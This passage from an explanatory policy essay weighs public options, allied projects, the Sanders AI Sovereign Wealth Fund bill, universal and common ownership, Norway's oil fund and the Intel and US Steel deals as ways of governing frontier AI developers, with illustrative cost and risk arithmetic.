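A waiver would not remove the externality, because companies that coordinated perfectly would behave like a monopolist and still refuse to pay for the $50 billion of tests. They could also use the talks to keep prices high or shut out newcomers. Each would still gain $60 billion by breaking its promise while the other kept it, unless someone punished the breach, and a government that did so would in effect be regulating them.

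### A public option

In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) propose an "AI public option", in which public institutions would build and run their own models alongside private ones. Private companies would have to at least match the public model to win customers. The name comes from the idea of a government health insurance plan that competes with private insurers.

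In *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* (2026), Schneier and Sanders give the example of Apertus, a language model that two Swiss technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. The Swiss federal government helped to fund it. Its makers used appropriately licensed training data and an existing supercomputer that runs on hydropower, and anyone can use the model for free. Apertus has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Schneier and Sanders estimate that it is perhaps a hundredth the size of the largest corporate models.

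They estimate that Apertus is about a year or two behind the major corporate models, and argue that it is good enough for most uses. That is a long gap in this race, since the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind in December 2026. The leading companies don't have to worry about a competitor that far back, so Apertus doesn't affect the pace of the race. A public model that caught up could make things worse by adding another team close behind the leader.

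Competition from a public model works best on qualities that customers notice and want, such as price, privacy and honest sourcing of data. Few customers will switch to a public model such as Apertus because a rival's model might help a stranger build a weapon, so a public option puts little pressure on companies to reduce the risks their models pose to people who aren't their customers.

Schneier and Sanders illustrate the case for public control with a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had flagged the attacker's violent conversations with ChatGPT, and employees wanted to alert the police, but the company refused. A public competitor could decide openly when to report such conversations, but its rules would apply only to its own users. OpenAI would still decide when to report conversations with ChatGPT.

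A public option could do more for safety by helping regulators. Sitaraman and Pascal combine public models with utility-style regulation of private AI companies. Staff who have trained a large model themselves would be harder to mislead about the cost of a precaution. A public laboratory could also show that a safeguard works before the law requires it. It would need access to the newest private models, because a safeguard that works on a two-year-old model may fail on the latest one.

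### Sharing a project with allies

Other proposals would move the most dangerous work into a joint project between several governments. Belfield describes a public-private partnership in which the United States, its allies and leading companies would build a computing centre and train frontier models there. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which American allies shared the costs and received access according to their contribution. The partnership would start with a pilot and might later absorb the remaining private and national projects.

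Belfield compares the allied project with private companies and a purely national project on seven criteria. He ranks the allied project first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding hostile competition and resistance to misuse. He ranks a national project first only for security, and private companies first only for feasibility. The rankings are his own judgement, but he gives reasons. For instance, he suggests China might be less afraid of a sudden attack if Washington first had to persuade several allies to take part. This addresses Katzke and Futerman's worry that a purely American project could provoke a war.

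*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the research group Forethought, offers a more detailed plan, based on the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964. Members put in capital, and their share of the votes depended on their use of the system. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and was guaranteed at least 50.5%, but important decisions also needed allied votes worth 12.5%. Private companies competed to build the technology. Intelsat covered the globe by 1969, and in 1973 the United States accepted a cap of 40% on its votes.

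Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this structure to AI. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give a model and whether to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, and the leaders of every founding country could switch off its data centres.

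The ban would end the race among the members' own companies. The allied votes would also reduce the externality, because more of the possible victims would have a say. In the trillion-dollar example, a US government that counted only American losses would accept a risk of up to about 3%. The nine founders produce a little over two-fifths of the world's output, so by the same arithmetic they would accept up to about 2%. That is still above the 0.9% that would be right for the whole world, and the 2% limit would apply only when the United States needs their votes.

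Intelsat shows that countries can share an important technology while one of them stays in charge. It is weaker evidence that they can agree on restraint, because its members wanted to launch satellites as quickly as possible and their armed forces had separate systems. Intelsat also took two years to negotiate, from 1962 to 1964, when the United States was far ahead and under no real pressure from its partners. Forethought describes its AI plan as work in progress, and worries that such a project might be bureaucratic and concentrate too much power. China would probably not be part of the project at first.

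### What only an owner can do

A regulator could impose many of the precautions that people want from a state-owned developer, including compulsory tests, guarded buildings and a veto over releases. With emergency powers, it could also have ordered OpenAI's two-week pause in August. In each case, officials can either describe what the developer must do or refuse its request.

Much of the work of making AI safe is harder to put into a rule. Somebody has to decide which of two untried research ideas deserves the best people, or whether to abandon a promising kind of model because nobody can understand how it reasons. A regulator can forbid a company to release a model until it solves a safety problem, but can't make the company try hard to find a general solution rather than the cheapest one that will pass the test. In Hart and colleagues' terms, the contract leaves these decisions open, so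 the owner makes them. A state that owned OpenAI could move half of the company's researchers to safety work immediately and give the results to every competitor.

Governments can fund safety research without owning a developer, as they fund medical research, and can make access to the newest models a condition of a licence. But a grant doesn't let them redirect the several thousand people who already work at the company and know its systems best.

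The power to give direct orders is therefore a real advantage of ownership. Its value depends on how much of the danger comes from research choices that rules cannot control, and on whether officials would make better choices than the company's managers. A government rushing to beat China could use the same power to move safety researchers onto building the next model.

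## Who gains and who pays under each form of ownership?

A government must acquire a developer before it can direct it as its owner, and the method of acquisition determines who pays. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion. The government could buy every share at the market price, seize them all without payment, make the company hand over half, or accept a gift of 5%. It could also wait until the company collapses and then buy its data centres and chips for $90 billion. The table uses invented figures to show the change in each side's wealth, in billions of dollars.

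| Arrangement | Public, at first | Private shareholders, at first | Public, if the value then doubles | Public, if it then halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase at the market price | 0 | 0 | +1,000 | −500 |
| Seizure without payment | +1,000 | −1,000 | +2,000 | +500 |
| Compulsory transfer of half the shares | +500 | −500 | +1,000 | +250 |
| Donation of 5% | +50 | −50 | +100 | +25 |
| Purchase for $90 billion after a collapse | 0 | No further loss | +90 | −45 |

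Seizure would transfer the most, but the US government would probably owe the shareholders compensation, which would turn the seizure into a purchase.

### Why a fair price shares out little

A purchase at the market price makes the public no richer, because the price already includes the profits that investors expect. Suppose investors think the company has an even chance of being worth $1.6 trillion or $400 billion in a few years. Leaving aside interest and the reward for taking risks, they will pay $1 trillion for it today. A government that pays the same has an even chance of gaining or losing $600 billion. Taxpayers gain only if the company does better than investors expected.

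Taxpayers might start with a loss, because the buyer of a whole listed company usually has to offer more than the market price. A 25% premium on a company valued at $1 trillion would move $250 billion from taxpayers to shareholders. The government can borrow more cheaply than a private buyer, but mainly because taxpayers bear the risk that the investment fails.

A government that bought a company to stop an unsafe release would still pay the owners for the profits they expected from it, because the market price would include those profits. In the earlier example, the owners expected to gain $176 billion on average from a release that would cost everyone else $400 billion.

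Who bears the cost of later precautions also depends on who owns the shares. If a delay cut the company's value by $200 billion, taxpayers would lose all of that after a full purchase, $100 billion after a transfer of half the shares and $10 billion after a donation of 5%. If a regulator ordered the same delay at a privately owned company, shareholders would bear the loss, apart from any fall in tax revenue.

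### What the Sanders bill would do

The most detailed plan for a compulsory transfer is Senator Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. It would tax any corporation or partnership that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI, and the company would have to pay in shares. Four kinds of business count as AI:

- developing, distributing or selling models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations
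- running large AI data centres
- making chips, computers and other equipment for training or running AI at scale
- researching or making advanced robots

The tax would therefore reach Nvidia and many robot makers as well as OpenAI.

Each company would issue enough new shares to give the Treasury 50% of the total. *An End to AI Competition?*, from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to create another 100 for the Treasury. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but each share would be worth half as much. The new shares would match the existing classes, so if a founder held shares with ten votes each, the Treasury would get the same number of ten-vote shares.

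The Treasury would also receive one share for every share the company issued later, including those it gave to staff. This would keep the public's stake at 50% but make raising money expensive. If new investors put in $10 billion, the company would be worth $10 billion more, and the public would own half of that increase without paying for it. That half, $5 billion, would come from the existing private shareholders. According to EconoTimes' *Bessent Says Anthropic Founder Plans Large Trump Accounts Donation* (2026), Anthropic raised about $93.5 billion when it first sold shares on the stock market. Under the bill, raising that sum would have cost its earlier private shareholders about $47 billion. AI companies would have a strong reason to borrow instead, and more debt would make them more likely to go bankrupt.

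Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from AI. Google could no longer own DeepMind or pay for its research out of advertising profits. The public fund would hold half of the new AI company and none of Google's search business. No entity engaged in another business could own an AI company. Read literally, this would force Microsoft to give up its stake in OpenAI. The wording leaves it unclear whether a pension fund could keep its AI shares.

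An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund. The president would appoint its seven members, with the Senate's consent, from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader (four seats) and the Speaker of the House (three seats). The commission would have a chair, a vice-chair, and one member each for labour, fund management, AI, privacy, and public safety or national security. No more than four members could belong to the same party. Members would serve for five years and could not own shares in the companies. They could not have worked for one in the previous two years, and could not join one for five years after leaving.

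The commission would vote the fund's shares, publish its votes every quarter and put as many representatives on each company's board as the shares allowed. It would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, but not profit beyond solvency. Its board representatives could pursue these goals even at the other shareholders' expense. The commission would be barred from using its votes to coordinate competing companies, but the American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this ban when every representative has the same goals.

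These rules could make the shares less valuable. If investors thought the rules would cut the $1 trillion company's value by 20%, the public would receive $400 billion and private shareholders would lose $600 billion. The American Action Forum would count the $200 billion difference as waste, because it expects fewer new products. Senator Sanders could reply that some of it was profit from things the companies should not have been doing.

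### Can the fund pay everyone $1,000 a year?

Senator Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that a 5% payout could give everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million people.

The $7 trillion is harder to check, because the companies covered would have to be worth $14 trillion in total. *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) gives valuations of $852 billion for OpenAI and $965 billion for Anthropic, the best-known developers. Half of their combined value is about $910 billion, which is only 13% of the fund and would pay each American about $134 a year. The rest would have to come from chipmakers, data centres, robot makers and AI businesses that belong to companies like Google and have no share price of their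 own.

Nobody would have a right to the $1,000 either, because the bill only authorises Congress to spend up to 5% of the fund's average value each year, minus running costs. Congress could send out cheques or spend the money on health care, education, housing or the environment.

The most serious objection is that the fund might not have the cash. Reuven Avi-Yonah, a tax law professor at the University of Michigan, supports giving the government more control over AI companies. But he points out in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* that these companies don't typically pay dividends, so the government would have to sell shares to raise money. If it kept selling, it would eventually have no shares left. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute told Mueller that he expects no dividends "in any normal sense for a very long time".

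When reporters asked Senator Sanders what would happen if the companies kept making no profit, he said Americans could not lose money because "We're not buying it. We're getting it" (Munis (2026), in *'Make AI work for ordinary people'*). His reply addresses the risk of losses, but it doesn't explain where $350 billion a year would come from. To fund that payout from dividends, the companies would have to distribute $700 billion a year, since private shareholders would receive the other half.

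Selling shares would solve the cash problem but reduce the fund's control. If the fund sold 5% of its holding every year, its stake in each company would fall from 50% to 47.5% after one year, 38.7% after five and 29.9% after ten (50% × 0.95<sup>*n*</sup> after *n* years). The holding would keep its value if share prices rose by about 5.3% a year, but the matching rule would not restore the lost stake, because it applies only to newly issued shares.

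The bill also states that no payout may require the sale of shares. Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, the law professors whose work Senator Sanders drew on, seem to read it differently. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, they argue that with such a large stake the fund could sell shares regularly without diluting its influence. A 30% holder can still be the largest shareholder, but the fund would fall below half of the votes with its first sale.

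The two professors had earlier suggested borrowing against the shares instead. If the fund borrowed $350 billion at the end of each year at 4% interest, and paid none of it back, it would owe about $4.2 trillion after ten years. That might be manageable if share prices had doubled. If its shares were still worth $7 trillion, a 40% fall in prices would leave the fund with nothing after its debts, and the public could then lose money even though it had received the shares for free.

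Avi-Yonah considers two other ways for the government to raise cash. It could use a golden share to force companies to pay dividends, or it could collect more shares as a tax every year, which might eventually leave private shareholders with almost nothing. Forced dividends would leave the companies with less to spend on chips and research, which people who want AI development to slow down might see as an advantage.

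The government already has a claim on the companies' profits through corporation tax. Avi-Yonah cites the economist Dean Baker, who compares the 21% tax to a 21% partnership, since companies can also use their losses to reduce later tax. The public now gets 21 cents of each dollar of taxable profit. If it also owned half the shares, its claim would rise to about 60 cents (21 cents of tax plus half of the remaining 79). A 5% stake would raise it only to about 25 cents.

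### Smaller stakes

In *Sharing the Algorithm*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz had proposed a more modest measure than the Sanders bill. Their one-time tax, payable in shares, would give the public a stake in every large generative AI company but not control of it. They left the rate open and wrote that it should be high enough to give the public a say and to compensate workers and creators, but low enough not to drive away private investment. If the tax covered the same $14 trillion of companies, each percentage point would be worth about $410 per American.

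A tax payable in shares has some advantages over an ordinary tax on profits. The government would not have to wait for the companies to make a profit, and the companies could not report large gains to investors and none to the tax authority. The tax also would not take cash from a company that was short of it.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz consider giving the shares directly to the public, which would make the benefit obvious to everyone who received them. They expect the public would then lose most of its influence, because most small shareholders are passive. A fund could cast the votes as a block, but people would depend on politicians for the money.

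OpenAI reportedly offered a much smaller stake, worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each American. If the government sold 5% of the stake every year and shared out the proceeds, each person would get about $6 a year. According to Deutscher, the government might also take 5% of other developers, and 5% of Anthropic would be worth another $48 billion. Munis reports that Sam Altman told Senator Sanders he supported public ownership of shares in AI companies, but not a 50% stake.

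OpenAI's existing shareholders, including its staff, would pay for the gift through the dilution of their shares, but they might still profit if the government became more lenient. Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026), in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, call the voluntary approach a mistake, and in their other article on the bill they call it bribery to stall regulation. They offer no evidence of such a bargain, and OpenAI has publicly asked for common rules. But such a bargain could easily leave the public worse off. In the earlier example, extra testing reduced the expected harm to everyone else by $200 billion. If the government dropped that requirement in return for 5% of the $1 trillion company, the public would gain $50 billion in shares but face $200 billion more in expected harm.

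A gift also depends on whoever negotiates it. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect a voluntary deal to bring non-voting shares or a share of revenue, which a later administration could give up without asking the public. Later administrations might also want to use the shares for other purposes. According to Mueller's *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* (2026), progressives are already considering how to use government stakes in companies after the 2028 election.

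### Children's accounts and pensions

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent prefers to put AI shares into Trump Accounts, which would favour families with children. If the government divided 5% of OpenAI equally among the roughly 73 million Americans under 18, each child would get shares worth about $580. A childless worker who lost their job to AI would get nothing. The accounts would at least give each child property of their own, which Congress could not spend on something else.

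Some of this sharing is already happening through private gifts. *Trump Accounts explained* (Revell, 2026) reports that the government puts $1,000 into a Trump Account for each child born between 2025 and 2028, and that SpaceX and its owner, Elon Musk, will add two SpaceX shares to every active account. *Gwynne Shotwell's $300 million SpaceX pledge to Trump Accounts* (Lake, 2026) reports that Shotwell, the company's president, has pledged 2 million shares worth $300 million. At that price of $150 a share, the two shares in each account would be worth $300. New Treasury rules allow wealthy people to give shares in their own companies this way if the gift goes through a charity. One of Anthropic's seven founders also plans a large donation, though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has not revealed who or how much. These gifts could spread a little AI wealth to millions of children, but the donors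 decide how much.

Many Americans already own AI shares through their pensions. Bearer-Friend and Polcz report that state and local pension funds hold $5.3 trillion for 14.9 million workers and 12 million retirees. New York State's fund had about 43% of its money in listed shares. A compulsory transfer would also take half the value of these funds' AI shares. Public pensions usually promise a fixed income, so taxpayers might have to cover any shortfall, while people with individual retirement accounts would bear their own losses.

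Most people would probably still gain from the Sanders bill, at least on paper. Each American's share of a $7 trillion fund would be about $20,600. Someone who owned $30,000 of AI shares would lose $15,000 and gain that larger claim on the fund. Someone with $100,000 would lose $50,000, which is more than the claim would be worth. The break-even point is about $41,000. But owners can sell private shares whenever they like, while a claim on the fund is worth only what Congress chooses to pay out. If Congress paid $1,000 a year, the person with $30,000 of shares would need 15 years to recover the loss, ignoring any change in prices.

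### When AI shares fall

If AI shares lost a quarter of their value and did not recover, the $7 trillion fund would be worth $5.25 trillion, and the yearly payment would drop from about $1,030 to $770. A government that borrowed $1 trillion to buy a company just before such a fall would lose $250 billion and still owe the full $1 trillion.

Senator Sanders's office says the companies would bear any losses, not the government. The office is right that the Treasury would not lose money spent on shares, because it would not have bought any. But families who relied on the payments would lose income, and a government that had built health or housing programmes around them would have to cut the programmes or raise taxes. Such payments can vary widely. Alaska's oil fund paid each resident $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025, according to the bill's findings.

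Norway invests its oil money in shares of thousands of foreign companies, so its fund does not depend on the price of oil alone. The American fund would own only shares in AI companies, and the rule on sales would make it hard to buy anything else. One good reason to accept the risk of relying on one industry is that if AI replaces a lot of workers, AI companies may become very profitable just as wages fall, so the shares would work like insurance. They would be poor insurance if competition between developers passed most of the gains on to customers.

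Public ownership could also increase the pressure for a bailout. The bill forbids using the fund's money to rescue an insolvent AI company, but Congress could still use ordinary tax revenue. Congress would find it harder to let a large AI company fail if every voter expected a yearly payment from the industry. Avi-Yonah warns that voters may also blame a government that owns part of a company for failing to stop the harm it does. The government already faces this conflict on a smaller scale. By late November it had stakes in 41 private businesses and might take one in Nvidia, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

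Schneier and Sanders's proposal to take over OpenAI and Anthropic if investors decide the companies are worthless would avoid paying shareholders a trillion dollars, but the companies would still have lenders. Suppose a failed developer owes $150 billion and has data centres and chips worth $90 billion. If the government takes on all the debt, it bails out the lenders in full and taxpayers lose $60 billion. If it buys only the equipment from the bankrupt company for $90 billion, the lenders lose the $60 billion. In both cases, shareholders, including staff who took part of their pay in shares, have lost everything.

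The low price of $90 billion would be fair for what was left of the company. Taxpayers could expect to gain only if panic had pushed the price too low or if the company recovered better than other buyers expected. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US government made about $23 billion on its rescue of the insurer AIG but lost more than $10 billion on General Motors. A research laboratory without customers would also need money every year, about $60 from each American if it cost $20 billion to run.

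### People in other countries

The Sanders bill's findings call AI a product of humanity's collective intelligence and state that the wealth it generates "must benefit humanity", but the payments would go only to people in the United States. A Kenyan novelist whose books helped train a model would get nothing, despite having the same claim to repayment as an American one. If the $350 billion were shared equally among everyone in the world, each person would receive a little over $40 a year.

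Foreign shareholders would also help to pay for the fund. Bearer-Friend and Polcz count this as an advantage, because issuing new shares would dilute the holding of a Saudi state fund that the United States could not easily tax directly. It would also dilute the holding of a Dutch pension fund. If foreigners own a fifth of the companies, $1.4 trillion of the $7 trillion would come from them. A purchase at the market price would leave these investors much better off, although foreigners without shares would again get nothing.

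Other governments could tax what AI companies earn in their countries, but they could not all copy the Sanders bill. If the United States and France both applied it to OpenAI, each would be entitled to half of the company. Each time OpenAI issued shares to one government, it would have to issue more to the other to restore its half, until private shareholders owned almost nothing.

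## Would public shareholders make AI companies more careful?

A public fund could own half of OpenAI and pay citizens from the returns without changing how careful the company is. Some supporters of broad equity ownership hope that owners who also live with the harm a company does would want it to take more care. Research on oil companies and airlines gives some idea of whether they would.

### Owning a slice of everything

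A universal owner is an investor with a small share of almost every listed company. The usual examples are large pension funds and index funds, which buy shares in every company in a market index. If an oil company's emissions help to flood a factory, a universal owner loses money on the factory, so it should want the oil company to pollute less even if that company then earns less.

Gordon (2022) argues in *Systematic Stewardship* that managers of diversified funds should support shareholder proposals that reduce systematic risk, which is risk to the whole market that investors can't avoid by diversifying. *Universal Ownership in the Anthropocene* applies this idea to rare, extreme disasters, the kind people fear from AI.

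Suppose an index fund owns 1% of every listed company, including the $1 trillion AI company whose release has a 2% chance of doing $20 trillion of harm to others. A quarter of that harm ($5 trillion) would fall on the other listed companies, and the rest on people's lives, wages and homes. On average, the release earns the fund $1.76 billion through its AI shares and costs it $1 billion through its other shares, so the fund approves the release.

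Diversification still makes the fund far more careful than the company's other owners, who would accept any risk below about 17%. The fund's limit is about 3%, and it would drop to the 0.9% that suits the whole world only if all the harm fell on companies the fund owned.

Real funds are less broadly diversified than this. In *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, Tallarita (2021) studied index funds that held shares in the oil company Exxon and were run by the three largest asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. Funds weighted more heavily towards oil companies than the market held about 40% of the three managers' Exxon stock. Tallarita then simulated a climate measure that would cost oil companies $1 trillion and bring all other companies $1.3 trillion. Among the 20 funds with the largest Exxon holdings, those that would gain held 8.2% of Exxon's shares and those that would lose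 held 4.9%. Together, the 20 funds would lose about $1 billion, although the market as a whole would gain $300 billion.

Tallarita acknowledges that the result is sensitive to the inputs. When he cut the market's gain to $200 billion, the funds opposed to the measure held three times as many Exxon shares as those in favour. When he spread the benefits in proportion to company size, BlackRock's funds switched from a loss to a gain. We therefore can't use the simulation to predict how funds would vote on an AI release, but it shows that a fund with a lot of technology shares could oppose a precaution that benefits most other investors.

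Tallarita has three other objections:

- **Prices.** Share prices probably understate climate damage, and private investors give the distant future too little weight. The second problem matters less for AI if a catastrophe could come within a few years. The first may be worse, because investors have no past AI catastrophe from which to estimate the cost.
- **Duties.** The same manager may run a technology fund and a fund of the whole market, and owes a duty to the investors in both. A company's directors also owe duties to their own company, not to the rest of a shareholder's portfolio.
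- **Insulation.** Many companies are private or have a controlling shareholder who can ignore everyone else.

Meta is an example of the last problem. According to UAO Research (2026), an AI-assisted newsletter for large investors, Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61% of Meta's votes. The most popular proposal on AI governance at the company's May 2026 meeting got about 27% of the vote, which was unusually high.

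Supporters of the universal owner argument can point to Exxon's 2021 shareholder vote. The three big asset managers helped elect directors nominated by a small hedge fund, which had acted partly because it thought Exxon underestimated climate risk. Tallarita thinks Exxon's poor financial results explain those votes better than concern for the rest of the market. The legal scholar Madison Condon, who helped develop the universal owner argument, has also become more doubtful about it. ECGI's *The Battle for Investor Influence* reports her view that no single investor takes responsibility for overseeing companies.

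### Do shared shareholders soften competition?

Investors who own shares in rival companies might also weaken competition between them. If one airline cuts its fares to take passengers from another, an investor with shares in both loses more on the second than it gains on the first. Economists call such shareholding common ownership and usually worry about it because customers pay more. For AI, weaker competition might be an advantage if it gave developers more time to test their models.

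In *Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2017) tested the theory on US airlines, treating each route as a separate market. They measured common ownership using the airlines' market shares and data on who owned and could vote their stock, then compared changes in common ownership with changes in fares on the same route. Fares on the average route were about 3–7% higher than they would have been with separate owners. Passenger numbers fell as common ownership rose, which makes it less likely that fares rose simply because investors had bought into airlines where they expected demand to grow.

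Azar and colleagues also used BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, another asset manager, to estimate how common ownership affects airfares. Airlines were a tiny part of that deal, so expectations about fares probably didn't cause it. They estimated that common ownership raised fares by 10–12%, and that the purchase alone raised them by about half a percent.

*Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry* (Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi, 2022) argues that the link between common ownership and fares is probably spurious. The measure of common ownership depends on both market shares and share ownership, so the researchers replaced each in turn with placebo figures. The link remained when only the ownership figures were fake, but disappeared when only the market shares were. They also objected to the original study's assumption that shareholders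 kept full control of bankrupt airlines. At least one major airline was under bankruptcy protection in half of the quarters studied, and the link was much weaker when they changed that assumption.

In their reply, *A Refutation of “Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects”* (2022), Azar, Schmalz and Tecu found a fault in the placebo test. Suppose two airlines each have half of a route and one leaves. The critics set the departing airline's share to zero but left the other at 50%, so their supposedly fixed market shares changed whenever an airline entered or left a route. After correcting this, Azar and colleagues found a stronger link between ownership and fares than in their original study. The correction addresses the placebo test, but not the question of who really controls a bankrupt airline.

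Later evidence on index funds is more mixed. In *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, Azar and Vives (2025) found that fares rose with common ownership among airlines but fell with common ownership between airlines and other industries. Overall, the three largest asset managers were associated with lower fares. They explain this with a model in which one industry's expansion benefits companies in others, so investors who own shares across the whole economy want each industry to produce more.

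If that is right, a universal owner might want AI companies to move faster. Better and cheaper AI could raise profits at the banks, hospitals and factories in its portfolio, and it would weigh those gains against the risk of a catastrophe. A fund that owned only AI companies would not receive those gains, so it would have more reason to want its companies to compete less.

Even then, the effect would have to be strong. In the earlier example, two companies can each test a model for six months or release it at once. Each earns $90 billion if both test and $100 billion if both release at once, so an investor with equal stakes in both still prefers two quick releases. Common ownership helps only when testing is worth its cost to the two companies together. If testing also protected $12 billion of each company's own value, each would earn $102 billion if both tested. One company could still gain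 $48 billion by releasing first, but its rival would lose $60 billion. The first company's managers would hold back only if they valued each dollar of the rival's profit at 80 cents or more of their own company's.

Senator Sanders's fund would be an extreme case of common ownership, because it would own half of every large AI company and no other businesses. His bill forbids the fund from using its votes to coordinate rivals, but the fund's ownership might still weaken competition between them. Azar and colleagues argue that shared owners don't have to give instructions, because managers may compete less hard when no large shareholder pushes them to. But the airline studies measured fares, not safety. An AI company that expects the winner of a race to take most of the market may ignore pressure that would lead an airline to raise a fare by 5%.

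### The fund manager's decision

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders expect public shareholding to make the government less careful. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, they argue that a state with shares in AI companies will want the shares to rise, so it will remove regulations, suppress competition and encourage people to use AI where they shouldn't. If Nvidia's value grew from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the proposed fund's holding would double in value, so they expect its managers to support chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. They think AI billionaires are open to the idea because the billionaires expect to gain more from favourable policies than they would lose by giving up shares.

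Their argument works well for a fund whose managers are judged only on its value. If such a fund owned half of the $1 trillion company, the 2% release would add $88 billion to the fund's value on average. The $400 billion of expected harm to everyone else would not appear in the fund's accounts, so its managers would approve the release.

A fund that owned half of the whole industry would have a little more reason for caution, because a catastrophe at one developer could ruin the others through public anger or new laws. If a catastrophe wiped out half of the other AI companies' $13 trillion value, the fund would lose $3.25 trillion, or $65 billion on average at a 2% risk. That is less than $88 billion, so the manager would still approve.

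Senator Sanders's bill is meant to avoid this. It would require the commission to pursue public safety and to seek only enough profit to keep the companies solvent. On paper, that addresses Schneier and Nathan Sanders's objection. But the president and Congress would choose the commissioners, and voters would expect their yearly payment.

Citizens have a better reason for caution than a fund manager does, because they bear the harm as well as receiving the money. How careful they should be depends on how much they own. The table assumes that Americans suffer a quarter of the $20 trillion in harm and care only about their own gains and losses. It leaves out the benefits of using the model.

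| American public's stake in the company | Highest risk of catastrophe it would accept |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 5% | About 0.2% |
| 25% | About 0.9% |
| 50% | About 1.8% |
| 100% | About 3.2% |

If the public received a quarter of the gains and bore a quarter of the harm, it would accept as much risk as the whole world should. The most useful form of the universal owner argument is that owners make good decisions for everyone when their share of the profits matches their share of the harm. With a larger stake, the public would accept too much risk, so increasing its stake is not always safer. For example, the public would narrowly refuse the 2% release if it owned half of the company, but approve it if it owned all of it.

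### Norway's two interests in oil

Schneier and Nathan Sanders cite Norway as a warning. They write that its sovereign wealth fund holds large stakes in oil companies but doesn't seem to have steered them towards greener policies. They also write that the government's dependence on those companies has held back its action on climate change.

Norway's oil fund is separate from the state's financial interest in Norwegian oil. The fund invests only abroad and usually owns a small percentage of each company. The state owns about two-thirds of Equinor, the national oil company, directly rather than through the fund, and it taxes oil companies' profits from Norwegian fields at 78%. The tax and the direct holding give the government a much stronger reason to protect Norwegian oil than the fund's holdings of a few percent in Shell or Exxon do.

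Schneier and Nathan Sanders would replace the AI fund with taxes on data centres' energy or on tokens. But a government that relied on a token tax would also want people to use more tokens. The US government already has a similar interest in AI companies' profits through its 21% corporation tax. If a delay cost a company's shareholders $200 billion in after-tax profit, the Treasury would lose about $53 billion in tax, compared with a $10 billion loss on a 5% stake.

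Owning shares in OpenAI gives the government a reason to favour it over Anthropic, whereas corporation tax gives the government the same interest in every profitable company. Ministers can also see a share price fall on the day they announce a new rule, but they might not notice the lost tax for years.

Norway's fund has some experience of using shares for purposes other than profit. An Ethics Council advised it on which companies to exclude, until the government paused the council's work. Temporary rules now prevent the fund from excluding any company on ethical grounds, according to ICAN Norge's *Hva skjer med Oljefondets investeringer?*, a timeline by campaigners against nuclear weapons. Wergeland and Lydersen report in *Ny rapport om oljefond-etikk* (2026) that the committee that reviewed the rules wants to allow investment in Western companies that make nuclear weapons. The committee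 would also give the central bank more responsibility for following up on companies in the fund, according to the Norwegian School of Economics's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). The nuclear proposal drew furious criticism, according to *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026), from Norway's News in English.

A rule requiring an AI fund to put safety first could therefore last only as long as politicians support it. The fund's votes may also have little effect. In May it opposed the reappointment of John Elkann as a Meta director, but UAO Research reports that all twelve directors won at least 82% of the votes.

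### What Intel and US Steel agreed to

The US government's arrangements with Intel and US Steel separate money from control in opposite ways.

In August 2025 the US government agreed to put $8.9 billion into Intel for about 10% of its shares. Most of the money came from grants that Congress had already funded for chipmakers. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote its shares with Intel's board on most matters, so it has little formal power over the company, though it gains when the share price rises.

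Mike Schmidt and Todd Fisher, who ran the chip programme under President Biden, responded to the deal by asking whether officials would set chip policy as national stewards or as shareholders. Others compared the deal to Chinese state capitalism. Avi-Yonah, who collects these criticisms, finds some of them exaggerated, partly because the chip market was never free. Taiwan's government gave massive support to TSMC, which dominates the market.

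The US government got its golden share in US Steel when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in June 2025. The government paid nothing for the share and receives no dividends, but US Steel needs the president's consent to move its headquarters, send production or jobs abroad, cut promised investment or, in some cases, close a plant. This gave the administration leverage to keep the unprofitable Illinois plant open.

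Copying each deal at an AI developer would have very different effects on the 2% release:

- **A stake on Intel's terms.** The government would profit from the release and could not use its shares to stop it.
- **An ordinary 5% voting stake.** The government could vote against the directors, but it would need allies with another 45% of the votes to remove them.
- **A golden share.** The government could stop the release if the agreement required its consent, and would lose no dividends by doing so.

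A golden share is therefore the best of these options for safety, if its vetoes cover the right decisions. The US Steel vetoes protect jobs and factories, but vetoes over an AI company would have to cover decisions such as releasing a model above a set level of danger, starting a very large training run, or moving model weights abroad.

Like a regulator's veto, a golden share can block a release but can't direct a company's research. The government could also use it for other purposes, such as keeping a data centre in a swing state, as the Illinois plant suggests.

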